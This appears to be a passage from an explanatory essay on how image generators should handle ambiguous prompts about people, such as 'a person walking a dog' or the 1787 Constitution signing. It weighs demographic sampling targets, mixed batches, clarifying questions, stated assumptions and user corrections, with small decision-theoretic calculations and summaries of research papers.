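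Equal shares are simple, and they give uncommon groups a good chance of appearing in a small batch. But they depend on how someone divides people into groups. If the groups are white and Asian, half the dog walkers are Asian. Splitting Asian into South Asian and East Asian raises that to two-thirds, even though the prompt and the users are the same.

Population shares match something real, but somebody still has to choose the population. The dog walker could represent the world, the user's country or that country's dog owners. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5 percent of US workforce statistics. That is a fault if the pictures are supposed to represent US workers, but it matters less to an advertiser who wants one picture of a friendly-looking plumber.

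A batch of four can't match most populations exactly, because any group's share of it must be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, rounding to the nearest possible share would leave it out of every batch. Drawing each person at random in the right proportion would include the group in 19 percent of batches and give it the right share over many users. A single batch therefore can't show whether a system meets its target. Even a system equally likely to draw a man or a woman each time would produce two of each in only 37.5 percent of batches.

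Smith and colleagues ask researchers who claim that a system is fair to justify their target and decide in advance how large a deviation from it they will accept. They also warn that a system can produce equal numbers of men and women and still serve one group badly. For example, all the men might be recognisable as plumbers while half the women hold tools that don't exist.

A third possible target is the mix of people that users intend. This target best fits the aim of giving users what they want, but it would reproduce habits such as thinking of a man as the typical person. It also gives no guidance for users who had nobody in mind.

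### Sampling in proportion to what the input allows

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea of likely intentions more exact, although it concerns blurred photographs, not prompts. In 2020, a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. The paper shows how a program that always chooses the most likely answer can produce errors like this, even if it uses the evidence well.

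Their illustration uses cats and dogs. Suppose 80 percent of the animals in a collection are dogs, and the photographs are so blurred that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that it shows a dog is still

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

If a dog is more likely than a cat, a program that maximises accuracy will draw a dog every time and never a cat. An image generator that always draws the most likely kind of person when asked for a dog walker can leave out people from small groups in the same way.

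Jalal and colleagues propose that the program should choose at random, in proportion to what the input leaves possible. In the example, it would draw a cat a third of the time. They call this *conditional proportional representation*. If *y* is the blurred photograph, *x*\* the original and *x̂* the program's picture, then for every group *g*,

Pr(*x̂* in *g* | *y*) = Pr(*x*\* in *g* | *y*)

This rule doesn't depend on a list of groups. If the program samples whole pictures in the right proportions, the proportions are right for Asian people as a whole and for South Asian and East Asian people separately. Jalal and colleagues prove that such sampling is the only method that satisfies the rule for every possible grouping. By contrast, they show that if the blur makes South Asian and East Asian faces hard to tell apart, a program can't give every group the same success rate under both groupings.

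Jalal and colleagues reduced pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs to 8 by 8 pixels. When PULSE reconstructed them, it turned 101 cats into dogs and 10 dogs into cats. The sampling method made similar numbers of errors on each animal, 70 on cats and 59 on dogs, but these were 56 percent of the cats and only 12 percent of the dogs. They acknowledge that the smaller group will always have the higher error rate under their rule, and that people who think historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention may reject it.

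When the rule is applied to prompts, the user's words take the place of the blurred photograph, and the picture the user wants takes the place of the original. If 10 percent of the people who type the 1787 prompt want a reimagining, each picture would have a 10 percent chance of being one, and about 34 percent of batches of four would include at least one. A system that always followed the most likely intention would include none, and the search formula, with the figures used above, would put one in every batch. The three systems would return different batches even if they all had the same correct estimate of what users want, because they are designed for different aims.

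The comparison with blurred photographs is less helpful for the dog walker, because every blurred photograph has an original, whereas many users probably have no picture in mind that the system could recover. An image generator also learns its proportions from captioned pictures, not from what users want, so a model that draws men nine times out of ten may be sampling accurately from the wrong distribution.

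### Whether to vary the delegates at all

A small calculation can also account for the harm from unwanted pictures. Suppose a share *p* of the users who type "delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787" want accuracy, and the rest want a reimagining. Getting at least one usable picture is worth 1 to a user. A reimagined picture does harm *c* to a user who wants accuracy, and accurate pictures harm nobody.

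If every picture in the batch is accurate, only the users who want accuracy get something usable, so the average value is *p*. In a mixed batch with one reimagined picture, everybody gets something usable, but the users who want accuracy also pay *c*:

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *pc*

The mixed batch is better only if 1 − *pc* is greater than *p*, which means

*c* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

At *p* = 0.9, mixing is worthwhile only if the unwanted picture does less than one ninth as much harm as a usable one does good. The harm may well be less than that for a teacher who ignores the unwanted picture and copies another. It is probably greater for a teacher who has the batch on a classroom screen, or who takes the picture as a sign that the system can't be trusted with history.

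This calculation is generous to the mixed batch, because it assumes that one reimagined picture will suit everyone who wants a reimagining. The theatre company needs a cast of Black women. A picture with a mixture of men and women from several ethnic groups would be no more use to it than an accurate one. If a share *r* of the users who want a reimagining could use the picture, the condition becomes *c* < *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. These are the largest costs at which mixing breaks even:

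| Share of users who want accuracy | Any reimagining will do (*r* = 1) | One in five can use it (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, even slight annoyance makes the accurate batch better. A low *r* seems realistic for a bare prompt, because the delegates could be reimagined as women, children, robots or the cast of a particular production.

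Even with a varied batch, the system therefore still has to infer what the user wants, because it must estimate *p* from context before deciding whether to mix. "For a history worksheet" might raise *p* to 0.99, which makes mixing a bad idea for almost any value of *c*. If the conversation has mentioned a recast musical, *p* may be very low, and the batch should consist mostly of the cast the user described. Nobody has measured *c*, and it probably varies a lot between users.

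The dog walker's case is much easier, because if the user has no view about skin tone, *c* is about zero and a varied batch does her no harm. Even the woman thinking of her grandfather would probably not mind three strangers as long as the fourth picture looked like him.

An accurate batch can still vary the ages, coats and poses of the delegates in the foreground. This gives the history teacher a choice without making the pictures less accurate. The theatre company would want every picture to show Black women, but it might welcome a range of ages and costumes.

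### How other people see the batch

The harm can also extend to people who never typed the prompt. A user usually picks one picture from a batch and puts it on a slide or a website, where nobody sees the others. Suppose every batch of doctors contains two men and two women, and 80 percent of users keep a picture of a man. Then 80 percent of the doctors in circulation are men. If the variety was meant to change what the public sees, it achieved very little.

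People can also share an unwanted picture without the rest of its batch. A screenshot of one racially mixed signing looks just as wrong on social media even if the other three pictures were accurate. The company may therefore be harmed more than the user, especially after what happened to Gemini in 2024, so it has a reason to be more cautious than the calculation for a single teacher would suggest.

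People who see the whole batch may read it as information. If one in four images of the signing shows Black delegates, a pupil could conclude that some delegates were Black, or that historians aren't sure. Besides Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, Smith and colleagues cite a 2015 study of image search by Kay, Matuszek and Munson as evidence that sets of pictures can change what people believe about the real share of each group. Neither study tested historical scenes. Still, viewers can't tell from an unexplained grid of pictures whether it shows options or what actually happened, and this matters much more for the delegates than for the dog walker.

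### When the product returns one picture

None of these methods helps if the user receives a single picture. Khanuja and colleagues report that platforms such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly typically show four to eight per prompt. Chat assistants have been less consistent, and any release can change the default. ChatGPT at first returned four pictures from DALL-E 3, but normally returned one after it switched to GPT-4o's image generator in 2025.

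Companies have practical reasons to return fewer pictures. Parmar and colleagues note that users often pay 5 to 10 cents per image on leading platforms and expect results quickly. At that price, a batch of four could cost 20 to 40 cents, mostly for pictures the user throws away. One picture is also easier to discuss and edit in a conversation.

With one picture, the coverage formula reduces to *q*, and the system has to choose one version. For the 1787 prompt, an accurate picture has an average value of *p*, and a reimagined one has an average value of at most (1 − *p*) − *pc*. The accurate picture is therefore better whenever more than half of users want accuracy, even if an unwanted reimagining does them no harm. For the dog walker, the system can still draw different people for different users, and a company that looked at a million requests could see any mix it had chosen. But each user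 would see only one person, with no sign that other users were shown someone different.

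## Asking the user, stating the assumption and revising the image

A chat assistant that returns a single picture can ask the user a question before drawing, state what it assumed, or revise the picture if the user objects. Asking first requires some effort from every user, while only those who got the wrong picture need to request a revision.

### A graph of what the user may want

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, describe a Google DeepMind system that asks the user questions first. A language model reads the prompt and builds a *belief graph*, a structured record of what the picture might contain. The graph lists entities, such as a breakfast and a table. Some entities come from the prompt, some are likely additions (a fork), and some describe the whole scene (the style or the time of day). Each entity has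 a probability of appearing and a list of attributes, with a probability for each possible value. Links between entities record relations, such as the breakfast being on the table. The language model also gives everything an importance score from 0 to 1.

The simplest version of the system chooses its question by calculation. For an attribute, it computes

score = importance of entity × importance of attribute × probability of entity × *H*

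where *H* is the entropy of the attribute's possible values. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one value is certain and highest when all the values are equally likely.

The system's instructions include a worked example for "a white rabbit running on grass". The rabbit's colour has an importance of 0.9, but the prompt already gives it, so its entropy and score are both 0. The rabbit's age has an entropy of 1.37 bits but an importance of only 0.1. Its breed has ten possible values, an entropy of 3.12 bits and an importance of 1.0. Breed therefore scores about 23 times as high as age, and the system would ask about the breed.

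The user can pick one of several suggested answers or type another. A language model adds the answer to the prompt and builds a new graph from the revised prompt. Users can also edit the graph directly, so someone picturing her grandfather could set the dog walker's age without waiting to be asked.

Hahn and colleagues point out that the graph doesn't describe what the image model tends to draw. It could give men and women equal odds even if the image model draws men nine times out of ten. A user who skipped the question about gender would then get the image model's default, unless the system picked a gender from the graph and wrote it into the prompt.

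### How much the questions helped

Hahn and colleagues tested three ways of choosing questions. The first used the score. The second gave a language model the graph and the conversation so far. The third gave it only the conversation and some written principles, such as not asking for the same information twice. Another language model simulated the user, with a detailed description of a target picture, and answered 15 questions.

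The researchers then measured how well each final picture matched the description, using VQAScore, on which 1 is the best result:

| Test set | No questions | Calculated score | Model given the graph | Model given principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

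Asking helped on all three sets, but the best score on ImageInWords was 1.8 times the baseline, not at least double as the paper claims. The best method didn't use the graph to choose its questions. Hahn and colleagues found that the model given the graph relied too much on the importance scores, which were sometimes poor estimates. The calculated score also had problems, and in one case it led the system to ask whether the picture should contain a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one.

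Human raters gave weaker support. They ranked four pictures against the target, three made after questions and one without. The paper reports that a picture made after questions came first in more than 80 percent of cases, but one of those three would come first 75 percent of the time by chance. When raters judged content, the picture made without questions came first in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the test set.

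In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, about 60 percent thought clarifying questions would be likely or very likely to help them. They were judging a proposed feature, and people may like the idea of questions more than answering fifteen of them. The simulated users always answered and always had a definite picture in mind, so they were much more like the woman thinking of her grandfather than the user who only cares about the autumn leaves.

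### Training a model to ask

Later systems also ask questions before drawing anything. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) uses a language model to list the ambiguous elements in a prompt, with a reason and a clarifying question for each. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trains a model to ask better questions.

Training starts from detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model splits each description into details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and writes a short request from the rest. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user that has the full description but reveals details only when asked. Qwen3-8B then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details it recovered.

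When the model was allowed one question per hidden detail and the user answered them all, it recovered 78.2 percent of the details after training, compared with 27.7 percent before. Training improved the model's questions but not its guesses, since without questions it recovered 13.6 percent after training and 14.8 percent before.

The researchers also tested the model with 76 people, who wrote prompts to reproduce a picture they could see and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture on average, down from 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds, down from 534, but the questions were about 21 words longer. The answers moved the picture nearly twice as far towards the target, though both movements were small (0.016 and 0.0085 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical). One reason may be that the participants' first prompts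 were already long, with a median of 74 words.

Learning when to stop asking questions was harder. When the trained models chose how many questions to ask simulated users, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average.

### When a question is worth asking

*Learning to Clarify* defines the value of a question as the improvement that the answer is expected to make to the result. If *U*(*y*) is how useful picture *y* is to the user, then

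value = E[max E(*U*(*y*) | answer)] − max E(*U*(*y*))

Each "max" stands for choosing the best picture given the information the system has at that point. The outer average runs over the answers the user might give. A question is worth asking only if this value outweighs the effort of answering it.

For the 1787 prompt, let *p* again be the share of users who want accuracy, and *c* the harm that a reimagined picture does them. A batch of accurate pictures is worth *p*, and a mixed batch is worth 1 − *pc*. Suppose that answering a question costs the user *k* and always leads to a usable picture. Asking is then worth 1 − *k*, so it beats both batches when

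*k* < min(1 − *p*, *pc*)

At *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05, the accurate batch has a value of 0.9 and the mixed batch 0.955. Asking is better only if *k* is below 0.045, meaning that the burden of answering is less than 4.5% of the value of a usable picture to the user.

The mixed batch does this well only because the calculation assumes that any reimagining will do. The table gives the largest cost at which asking breaks even, with *c* = 0.05 throughout:

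| Share of users who want accuracy | System returns one picture | Batch, any reimagining will do | Batch, one in five can use the reimagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.238 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Asking the user helps most when users are evenly divided over what they want and a batch of images is unlikely to include it. The theatre company can answer "a cast of Black women", which a system probably wouldn't guess. When 99 percent of users want historically accurate people, even a very quick question takes more effort than it saves.

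The user's answer helps only if the image model can draw what they ask for. If the model succeeds in drawing half of the reimagined casts, the most a question can gain over a single accurate picture at *p* = 0.9 falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would respond in situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Listing every drink is like returning a mixed batch, because it serves any customer but takes effort. When the customer's preference was unclear, people were more likely to list everything if there were few drinks and to ask if there were many. The question "Accurate or reimagined?" has only two options, but there are many ways to recast the delegates.

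In a second experiment, which used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", people also leaned more towards asking when a mistake would have serious consequences. This effect was small, about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 20 points for going from no uncertainty to a little. Participants rated imagined situations, so nobody had to answer a question or deal with a real mistake.

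If a user has no view about the dog walker, asking takes up their time without any benefit. The answer may also be misleading. Bigelow and colleagues' work suggests that people make up such details when asked, so a user who had no clothes in mind for the walker may still confidently describe some, and the assistant then has to draw them. Offering "no preference" as an answer would at least make it easier to decline.

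### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

If the dog walker is equally likely to belong to any of four age bands, the entropy of the walker's age is 2 bits. If 90 percent of users want accurate delegates and 10 percent want a reimagining, the entropy of the user's purpose is only 0.47 bits. A system that asked about whatever it was most uncertain of would ask about the dog walker's age and not about the delegates. But many users don't care how old the dog walker is, and the wrong delegates can make the picture useless.

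Hahn and colleagues' importance scores are meant to prevent this, but importance depends on what the picture is for. Hahn and colleagues assume that the cuisine in a breakfast picture matters more than the wood of the table. *Learning to Clarify*, which also uses a breakfast example, notes that the table may matter more in an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that people judge importance differently and that their system doesn't model these differences.

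A graph of visible things can also lead to more questions than necessary. For the delegates, it might prompt one question about skin tone, another about gender and a third about dress. Asking "Do you want the people who were there, or a different cast?" would settle most of this at once, but that question is about the picture's purpose, not an attribute of anyone in it.

Experiments with text support weighing consequences as well as uncertainty when deciding whether to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that estimates how much an answer would improve the result with systems that try to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the systems were about equally accurate, but those that tried to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times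 as many clarifying questions. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without such a method didn't reliably help, and above a low reasoning setting it asked very few questions.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the same principle with varying stakes. A correct guess was worth 1 point in a game about animals and 10 points in a medical diagnosis. Across several tasks and penalties per question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Applying it to image generation would be harder, because nobody has assigned points to errors such as a wrong coat or skin tone.

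### Stating what the picture assumed

A system can also make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts responses to incomplete requests into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. An image returned without a message looks to the user like the third, even if the system considered the alternatives.

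For the 1787 prompt, the system could add, "I showed the delegates as they were; I can recast them." The history teacher needs only a second to read this, and the theatre company learns that the system made a choice and can make a different one. If the system had recast the delegates, a pupil could learn from a similar sentence that the picture isn't a record of who was there.

The system can also use text to tell the user which visible details are arbitrary. A picture of a grey-haired dog walker can't show that the system picked her age at random, but it can say so in a sentence beside the picture and invite the user to describe someone else. Listing every choice would be tedious. A note that the walker is "a white woman of about sixty in a green coat" might also make her skin tone seem more significant than the user had thought. So the system still has to judge which assumptions are likely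 to matter.

A sentence stating the assumption can also be wrong. If a language model writes it from the prompt it sent to the image model, the sentence may describe a woman when the picture shows a man. Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man when asked for "a woman mover". Checking the finished picture first would catch some of these errors. The sentence also gets separated from the picture when somebody copies the picture onto a slide.

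*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule in OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, so context can override it. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Drawing the wrong picture doesn't destroy the user's files, so by the same reasoning an image generator has less need to ask first.

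The guidelines also vary by setting. In the first draft, OpenAI (2024) tied clarifying questions to an "interactive" mode, which developers could switch off to get only the requested content. That would suit a design tool with nowhere to display a question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. These passages cover assistants in general and don't discuss how people look in pictures.

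In 2025, users reported extracting instructions that told ChatGPT to generate images without first asking for clarification, unless the user was to appear in the picture, and to write nothing afterwards. If the instructions were genuine, they prevented ChatGPT in most cases from asking how a person should look or stating what it had assumed. Extracted instructions can be incomplete, and OpenAI may have changed these since.

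### Correcting the picture afterwards

If users can easily correct a picture, drawing first may be a better way to learn what they want than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with simulated users who could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. When corrections were possible, their system asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. None of the other methods they compared adapted this way.

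Suppose the system draws the delegates accurately and the users who wanted a reimagining ask for a change, at a cost *e* to each of them. Drawing first is then worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*e*, so asking beats it only if

*k* < (1 − *p*)*e*

At *p* = 0.9, answering a question would have to take less than a tenth as much effort as making a correction, because every user has to answer but only one in ten needs the correction. If *e* is 0.2, for example, *k* has to be below 0.02.

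However, 55 percent of users in Hahn and colleagues' survey said that having to revise their prompts repeatedly frustrated them often or very often. Some users also can't describe what is wrong with an image. A teacher may sense that the delegates' coats look odd without knowing what coats looked like in 1787. *Learning to Clarify* describes APPO, a system that lets users select the pictures they prefer and uses their choices to revise the prompt. Its developers warn that it has difficulty recovering a key element that the first prompt left out.

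Some users who get the wrong picture never object. Let *h* be the share of them who do. Asking then wins if

*k* < (1 − *p*) × [1 − *h*(1 − *e*)]

With *p* = 0.9, *e* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.5, the limit on *k* triples from 0.02 to 0.06. If a note beside the picture offering a different cast raised *h* to 0.8, the limit would fall back to 0.036. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how stating an assumption can reduce the need to ask.

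When dissatisfied users don't complain, the company also misjudges what people want. In this example, 10 percent of users wanted a reimagining, but only 5 percent of all users complained. A company that counted complaints would conclude that 95 percent had wanted accuracy, and would have less reason to offer anything else.

If a system nearly always draws dog walkers as young white people, and most users have no reason to want someone else, few will ask for a change. Those who do can get the person they wanted, but the next user who types the same prompt will probably get another young white person. The overall mix of people changes only if the company changes the default.

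### Guessing from location, language or history

A system could avoid asking by using information it already has about the user. The case for this is strongest when the information comes from the user's own requests. If the theatre company described its cast last week, the system could reasonably use that description when drawing this week's poster. In Dong and colleagues' flight test, the system likewise draws on the user's history. It is given the flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer, asking questions if necessary.

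There is also a case for using the user's location and language. Hahn and colleagues observe that "a breakfast plate" suggests different food in different cultures, and that a system without information about the user will probably draw a generic one. When a user in Nairobi types "a person walking a dog", a default that produces white people 96 percent of the time also implies a setting, and Nairobi would probably be a better guess. The user may expect a local street with local people on it.

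The objection is that such guesses stereotype the user. Where people live is only weak evidence of their appearance, which is itself only weak evidence of whom they want in a picture. A Norwegian woman of Pakistani descent who writes in Norwegian may get blond dog walkers every time. If the system used her name to guess her ethnicity, it might draw only South Asian people, which she may like even less because it shows that the system has classified her. European data protection law gives special protection to data that reveals ethnic origin, and a company that infers ethnicity from a name may fall under those rules.

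Using location to choose the setting avoids part of this problem. The system could place the dog walker in Oslo and draw people in roughly the proportions found there, instead of drawing the largest group every time. The user would see a varied population over many requests, and the system wouldn't need to guess her ethnicity. It could also tell her it had set the scene in Oslo, so she could correct it.

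Stored history can also mislead the system about what a user prefers. A user who accepted three pictures of white dog walkers may have had no view about skin tone. If the system records a preference anyway, it treats its own default as a fact about the user, and each accepted picture makes the supposed preference look stronger. Storing only what users actually asked for would prevent this, though even a stated wish may apply to just one project. For example, the theatre company's director may need accurate delegates next week for her daughter's homework.
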